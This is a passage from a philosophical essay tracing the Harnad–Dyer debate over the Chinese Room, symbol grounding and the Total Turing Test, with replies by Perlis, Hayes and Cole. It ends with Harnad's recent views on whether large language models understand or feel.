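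Someone could do the same to COUNT by consistently renaming its schemas SQ1, SQ2 and so on. The program would work as before, so the original names are no evidence that it understands numbers. But the renaming doesn't show that it lacks understanding either. A neuroscientist could number all the cells in someone's brain and describe their activity without mentioning arithmetic, and that person would still understand arithmetic.

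Harnad dismissed Dyer's comparisons with radios and neurons because neither is a symbol cruncher. He argued that even if a computer can simulate both, that does not make either of them a computer. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the brain as proof that programs can think, but it does not affect Dyer's narrower point about the radio, that a whole can have abilities its parts lack.

Harnad summed up Dyer's argument about simulated thought as "If T=SC then T=SC". The argument is no evidence for T=SC, but Dyer used it only to answer Searle's comparison with storms, which also rests on an assumption, that thinking is like rain.

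In *Harnad responds*, Harnad asked why thought should be an exception when simulated planets do not move and simulated furnaces do not heat. But a computer simulating a pocket calculator gives the same correct sums as the calculator. Harnad could reply that neither really adds. In the 1992 debate he even denied that a chess program plays chess, because nobody is there to play it. That position is consistent, but he and Dyer disagreed about whether running a program can produce somebody.

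Harnad had a similar answer to Dyer's simulated robot in a simulated room. He argued that a simulated room can provide only simulated grounding, just as a simulated airplane produces only simulated flight. Everything in the room is made of symbols, and a Total Turing Test (TTT) held there is just the ordinary Turing Test. He later agreed that a person, or a real robot able to pass the TTT, could interact with a virtual world and still have a mind. But he objected to making both the robot and its world virtual, because then no energy reaches a real sensor.

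Dyer had described grounding as a physical correspondence between symbols and real things. Harnad thought this was too weak, because an interpreter can supply the correspondence. He required the robot itself to have the causal capacity to recognise, handle, name and describe real objects as well as a person can. A robot connected to a virtual world could keep this capacity, since it could still recognise a real chair if it encountered one.

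Harnad was only guessing that most of the robot's internal work would be nonsymbolic, and his argument about interpretation does not depend on that guess. In *Digital Computers as Red Herrings*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that grounding symbols was easy because any transducer would do, including a teletype connected to someone who can see. He thought that defining "symbol" and "meaning" without relying on an observer was much harder.

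### Whether the Total Turing Test escapes the charge

If people can be wrong about a pen pal's mind, they can also be wrong about a robot's. But the Total Turing Test (TTT) leaves less room for interpretation, because someone who asks a robot for the red cup can see whether the robot brings it.

Shagrir's work on logic gates shows how connections to the world can help settle an interpretation. As Frances Egan explains in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, he imagines the same gate connected to two sensors and an arm in two different ways. He would call it an OR gate if the arm moves when either sensor responds, and an AND gate if the arm moves only when both do. The gate works the same way in both arrangements, so something outside it settles the interpretation.

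A robot could use the word "cup" perfectly and still have no mind. McDermott asked whether symbols that fit a robot's interactions with objects are therefore *about* those objects. He was tempted to say yes, but he knew Searle would say no and did not know how to settle the matter. Harnad granted that grounding symbols this way might not be enough for a mind, but he was sure a mind needs it.

Harnad called the stricter test that includes a person's neurons and molecules the TTTT, and joked that it was "getting too personal". He guessed that anyone who could build a robot that passed the TTT would already have solved the important problems, though studying the brain might help them build it. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* explains why even this test cannot guarantee a mind by contrasting minds with superstrings, the tiny strings that some physicists think matter is made of. Those physicists need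 superstrings to explain what they observe, but a complete explanation of how a body behaves would work equally well whether or not the body had a mind.

This makes it hard to see why passing the TTT should be better evidence of a mind than passing the TT. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, argued that Harnad's proposal conflicts with his own claim that no behavioural test makes it even probable that something thinks. Harnad also preferred the TTT because it rules out more theories and because the Chinese Room does not work against it. But if behaviour is equally compatible with having a mind and lacking one, the robot's behaviour is no more evidence of a mind than the pen pal's letters were. Harnad wrote in his later answer to Dyer that the science ends with the TTT, after which "the only thing left is trust".

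## How the disagreement was left

Dyer had the last word in the 1990 issue with *Finding Lost Minds* (Dyer, 1990), an eleven-page reply to Harnad's seven pages. The philosopher David Chalmers, in an annotated bibliography, lists its subjects as symbols, other minds and physically embodied algorithms. Three years later, Dyer cited the reply and his first paper for the claims that a person who carries out a program's instructions need not understand what the program understands, and that a mind connected to a virtual reality needs no physical transducers. Dietrich reprinted the first paper in a 1994 collection, *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons*, but Philosophie.ch's *Michael G. Dyer* lists no reprint of the reply.

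### Perlis's virtual mind

Donald Perlis, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also thought that a man who memorised the program would have a second mind. He defended this view against Harnad in the electronic debate that Hayes and colleagues published in 1992.

Dyer had imagined two personalities taking turns on one brain or occupying different parts of it. In Perlis's version, Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, and that mind, by working through the rules, produces a second mind at a higher level, much as a computer's machine language supports a program written in a more convenient language. Perlis called the second mind Virtual Jah-Sur. Searle can stay awake while Jah-Sur answers, and might even speak the answers aloud, carefully moving his mouth to make what seem to him odd noises. Jah-Sur would know that the noises were Mandarin words and might know nothing of Searle's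 effort to produce them. This improves on Dyer's split in time, which required Searle to be absent whenever the communist personality answered.

Perlis did not try to prove computationalism, and said he knew of nobody who had. He argued only that Searle had failed to disprove it. Computationalists expect a mind to arise at a higher level than the work that produces it, so they don't expect whoever does the work to share in that mind. Perlis compared Searle to someone who plays brilliant chess by following rules about pixels and motors, without knowing that he is playing a game.

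Harnad answered that Searle's argument was about plausibility and should not be judged as a proof. He found it implausible that Searle, or anyone else inside him, would understand Chinese, and thought this a good reason to reject computationalism. He added that nobody can prove a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, yet people still reach a sensible conclusion about stones.

Perlis thought this was simply a refusal to believe computationalism. He granted that the theory was implausible from many perspectives, but he thought the room made it no more so. Someone who doubts that symbol manipulation produces understanding could raise the same doubt about an ordinary computer with no man inside it.

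Harnad thought the man added a witness who can report that he is only matching meaningless shapes. But Perlis accepted everything in that report. Searle can testify that he himself understands nothing, and he would say the same whether or not memorising the rules had produced a second person, Jah-Sur. Perlis had the stronger argument on this point. Harnad could still ask why anyone should expect memorised rules to produce a second person, and Perlis, by his own account, was not offering a reason.

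### Whether Searle runs the program

Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist then at Stanford, thought Searle's report was irrelevant for a different reason. Programmers sometimes look for a mistake in their code by going through it with pencil and paper, pretending to be the computer. Hayes said that the program is not running when they do this. A program causes a computer to change state, but the programmer chooses to follow each step and can stop at any time. He thought Searle was in the programmer's position, so the room contained only a simulation of a computer running a program.

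Perlis replied that computer programs can be interrupted too. An operating system can suspend one job to run another, and a user can pause a program and resume it later, yet nobody concludes that the program was never running.

Hayes allowed that Searle might practise until the rules worked automatically. Then the program really would be running, but he expected it to take over Searle's attention and most of his body, leaving him in a kind of coma. To tell the two cases apart, Hayes suggested asking Searle "How's it going?" in English while waiting for an answer in Chinese. If Searle told the questioner to shut up because he was trying to keep track of the rules, no program would be running. The philosopher Ned Block disagreed, arguing that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them, and that an outburst in English would show only that the mechanism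 was faulty.

Harnad sided with Block. He imagined an abacus with a single bead, which moves once and which people interpret as meaning "Life is like a bagel". He saw no reason why it should matter whether a finger or a machine moves the bead. He argued that what counts as running a program should be settled without mentioning minds. He conceded that if Hayes ever found a criterion that was not arbitrary, people would have to reconsider the Chinese Room argument, and probably much of computationalism with it.

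Hayes's answer to Searle would have been awkward for Dyer. Everyone on Dyer's football field chooses to raise a hand and could leave at any time, but Dyer was certain that the field really adds. If volunteers can run an adding circuit, it is hard to see why Searle can't run a program.

Hayes also wondered what would happen if someone asked the automatic Searle, in Chinese, what was in his left trouser pocket, and whether his hand would creep down to find out without his knowing why. Harnad pointed out that this question goes beyond the Turing Test (TT), in which only symbols go in and out. To answer it by checking, the system has to connect the word for "pocket" to an actual pocket, which the Total Turing Test (TTT) requires.

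### Cole's virtual person

Dyer had defended the systems reply and also described a Chinese communist living in the man's brain. These are different answers to who understands Chinese, and David Cole separated them in a 1991 paper on artificial intelligence and personal identity. As Chalmers summarises it, Cole held that neither the man nor the system understands Chinese, but that a virtual person does, and that this person is no more identical to the system than an ordinary person is to a body.

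Cole argued for this with a "Kornese" room, which contains two distinct understanders. One system can't be both of them, since they would then be identical to each other. And if neither is the system, there is little reason to say that a single understander would be.

This weakens Searle's answer to the systems reply. Cole could agree with Searle that neither the man nor the system understands Chinese, and still say that somebody does. But Harnad's doubt remains, because Cole's argument depends on the program creating a person, and Harnad thought that person existed only in the interpretation.

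### The second round, in *Think*

Harnad and Dyer argued again in 1993, when the journal *Think* published a special issue on neural networks and symbolic AI. Harnad contributed a paper on using neural networks to ground symbols, Dyer wrote a commentary on it, and Harnad replied.

Dyer did not think neural networks went beyond computationalism. He thought they differed from traditional AI mainly in scale, since a symbol in traditional AI may stand for a whole proposition, while one in a network model usually stands for a single neuron. He then considered analog systems, which rely on their physical nature. Water running downhill, for example, finds its lowest level without calculating anything. A computer simulation of the water will never be wet, but Dyer asked whether it must lack any of the water's *organisation*. He thought this depended on how detailed the simulation was. If nature consists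 of indivisible units, as he took quantum physics to imply, a program could in principle have a symbol for each one, though he hoped a mind would not require so much detail.

Dyer agreed that if minds need a particular kind of matter, Harnad and Searle are right, and no computer can have a mind through its organisation alone. But he found no persuasive argument that minds do need this, and he raised two objections to Harnad's transducers.

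Dyer called the first problem "Out of Sight, Out of Mind." Suppose engineers build a system that can read and understand Harnad's paper and Dyer's commentary, then disconnect all its sensors and motors, including its eyes. According to Dyer, Harnad would have to say that the system loses its mind. That seems wrong, since people don't stop thinking when they lie still in a dark, quiet room.

Harnad accepted that if a symbol manipulator with a few trivial transducers could pass the TTT, removing the transducers would turn "the mental lights off". He thought this no stranger than believing that a computer simulating the planets would acquire a mind if reprogrammed to simulate a pen pal. He also doubted that such a machine could pass the test. He wrote that the brain mostly does transduction and analog processing all the way through, so a person who closes their eyes still has nearly all of that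 machinery at work.

This answer makes Harnad's guess about the brain more important than it was in 1990. If a robot that passed the TTT turned out to be mostly symbolic behind its sensors, he would have to say that unplugging the sensors ended its mind, even if everything else inside it kept running as before.

Dyer's second objection developed his 1990 example of a simulated room, with a mindlike system connected to a virtual reality. It led Harnad to accept a real robot in a virtual world, but not a virtual robot in one. With a virtual robot, he thought, no real energy was hitting a real sensor, so nothing remained except "the Cheshire cat's smile" and a lot of squiggles.

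An intermediate case is a real robot that passes the TTT but has had its cameras unplugged and the same signals fed into the wires behind them. Light no longer reaches its sensors, so by Harnad's remark about energy, the robot has lost what kept its symbols meaningful. Yet it could still recognise a chair as soon as someone plugged the cameras back in, and Harnad usually cared about that capacity. If the capacity is what matters, a mind can do without working transducers for a while, and Dyer can ask why it ever needed them. Harnad could answer that a program that has never had a body lacks that capacity.

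Harnad also returned to his question of why thought should be an exception when simulated furnaces give no heat. He himself suggested that the reason might be that, unlike heat, thought can be observed only by the thinker. Physicists attribute quarks to matter without observing them directly, so perhaps one could attribute thoughts to a program in the same way. Harnad didn't accept this, because nobody would say that a simulated universe contains real quarks. But quarks are part of what matter is made of, while Dyer believed that thought is a way of organising matter, so the comparison works only for someone who already thinks Dyer was wrong about that.

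Dyer concluded that the two sides were "essentially arguing over the definition of Mind". In his view, computationalists defined it by mindlike behaviour, usually behaviour good enough to pass the Turing Test or the Total Turing Test, while their opponents required an extra physical ingredient that they had yet to explain. He thought that until they explained it, people should judge possible minds by what they can do.

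Harnad replied that he did not define mind, since "we all know what it's like to be one". He asked only for a real capacity to pass the Total Turing Test (TTT), and took the rest on trust. Dyer's diagnosis doesn't fit his own commentary well either. Dyer began it with the *hypothesis* that minds arise from the organisation of matter, and said what would follow if that were false. If "mind" simply meant mindlike behaviour, there would be no such hypothesis to test.

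### Language models

Large language models learn to converse from huge amounts of human writing. Harnad has discussed them on his blog, often in conversation with the models themselves, and he still thinks that people project minds onto machines. He describes the habit more generally in *Propositionality*, a post about dogs, where he writes that people can't help putting what animals think into words, like someone adding thought bubbles to a cartoon. "The rabbit wants to escape" may be true, but the sentence is ours, not the rabbit's. He doesn't doubt that the rabbit has a mind, but with chatbots, he thinks people supply the mind as well as the words.

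In his 2026 post *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad suggested that people do this because, since language evolved, they had met only other humans who could use it, and so they have "no cheater protections" against a machine that can. In 1990 he had traced the machine's good sense to the interpreter. Now he wrote that language models "cheat", using a "Big Gulp" of text by people whose own words were grounded. This addresses a weakness in his comparison with tea leaves, because it explains how a chatbot can surprise its readers with something that other people wrote.

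Some of what a chatbot produces may not be second-hand. In another post on the same blog as *Propositionality*, Harnad admitted that he couldn't tell whether GPT had given him a new insight, because he didn't know what was already in its database. He added that people also reach insights by recombining the words of others.

Harnad wrote in the 2026 post that he was as confident that language models don't feel as he was that people do, and that this confidence came from empathy rather than philosophical argument. One of the chatbots, Anthropic's Claude, produced a good objection: if human empathy didn't evolve to deal with talking machines, Harnad's own empathy may mislead him about them too. Harnad responded by appealing to the Big Gulp, which may explain how a machine without feelings could write as chatbots do but doesn't rule out that they have feelings.

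Harnad doesn't think that adding cameras and arms to a language model will ground its words. Commenting on a video of a talking robot that used OpenAI's technology, he called its skills with objects a "toy", because it could handle only a few of the things it could talk about. Children, he argued, first learn to recognise things, then learn their names, and only then can learn much from being told. A robot would have to start the same way, and could then use a language model as a tutor. He had earlier made the same objection to attaching peripherals to a finished symbol system. If engineers built a robot that passed the Total Turing Test (TTT) by starting from a language model, he would have been wrong about how a robot must start, but by his own standard he should trust the robot.

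A seminar programme on Harnad's blog lists a November 2025 talk by Cameron Jones of Stony Brook University, "Do LLMs pass the Turing test? And what does it mean if they do?" Whether they pass depends on whose test one uses. Dyer required the testers to be about evenly divided over which candidate was the machine. He limited the conversation only in time and set no minimum length, so a machine might pass in a few minutes. Harnad required the machine to be able to keep corresponding as a pen pal for a lifetime if necessary.

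On the second question, Harnad's 1990 argument assumed that a machine had passed the Turing test, so an actual pass would not refute it. A pass could count against his older suspicion that a machine must be able to see and handle things before it can converse like a person. That evidence would be weak after a few minutes of conversation and much stronger after years, though Harnad could say that the machine relied on what other people had learned by seeing and handling things. Dyer would have us treat the machine as though it knows what it is talking about. But he also held that intelligence depends on the causal structure that produces the answers, which testers at a teletype cannot see.
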